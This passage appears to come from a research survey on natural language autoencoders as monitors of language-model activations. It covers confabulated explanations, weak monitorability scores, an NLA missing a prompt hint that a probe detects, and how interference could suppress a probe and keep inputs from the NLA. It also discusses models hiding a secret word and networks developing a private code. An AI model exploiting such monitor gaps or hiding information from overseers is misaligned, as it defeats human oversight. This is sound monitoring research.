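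Explanations also contain false details, such as quotations that don't appear in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more likely to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstruction score compares vectors and so doesn't measure whether a description is true. In Chen (2026), *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, standard training made explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. A different training reward kept the benefit and added them more slowly.

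*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether explanations help a reader tell a true description of a conversation from close but false alternatives. It used about 95 conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On a scale where 0% is an uninformed choice and 100% is a perfect ranking, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When the conversation itself was read instead, scores were 92% to 100%.

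In another test from the same study, Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation alone. A linear probe found this information in the activations, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint. An NLA can therefore miss something that a much simpler monitor detects, so it would work better alongside a probe than in place of one.

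Limited compute restricts how an operator could combine NLAs with probes. The original NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so explaining each token of a 1,000-token prompt would take about half a million tokens of output. In May 2026, Anthropic considered this impractical for monitoring a model at large scale during training. Running an NLA only on tokens that a probe flags would take less compute, but if interference suppressed the probe's score, the input would not reach the NLA.

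Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the computation needed by explaining the average activation over a window of tokens. Like mean pooling in a probe, this worked well for some kinds of information and badly for others. When Qwen3-8B invented facts, wider windows made the invention easier to detect until they extended beyond the passage that contained it. When models hid a secret word, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply, each wider window made the word harder to find.

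Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers at once, which helped it find concepts that were clearer in early layers. With longer training, performance on some tests fell even as reconstruction continued to improve, perhaps because the verbaliser replaced useful information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

These evaluations don't establish how NLAs perform on inputs designed to mislead them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, but only as a comparison for their measure of whether Claude suspected it was being tested. They also checked whether the two networks had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information, but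 neither check tests for interference.

The verbaliser's first layers take weighted sums of the activation, as a probe does, so interference can affect its output. Its later layers might correct for this when the combination of features is familiar, but they might not when it is new. Even an SAE with a more powerful encoder encoded new pairs of features as pairs from its training data. Researchers could test this by training an NLA on text that never combines two concepts, then checking whether its descriptions mention both when they appear together.
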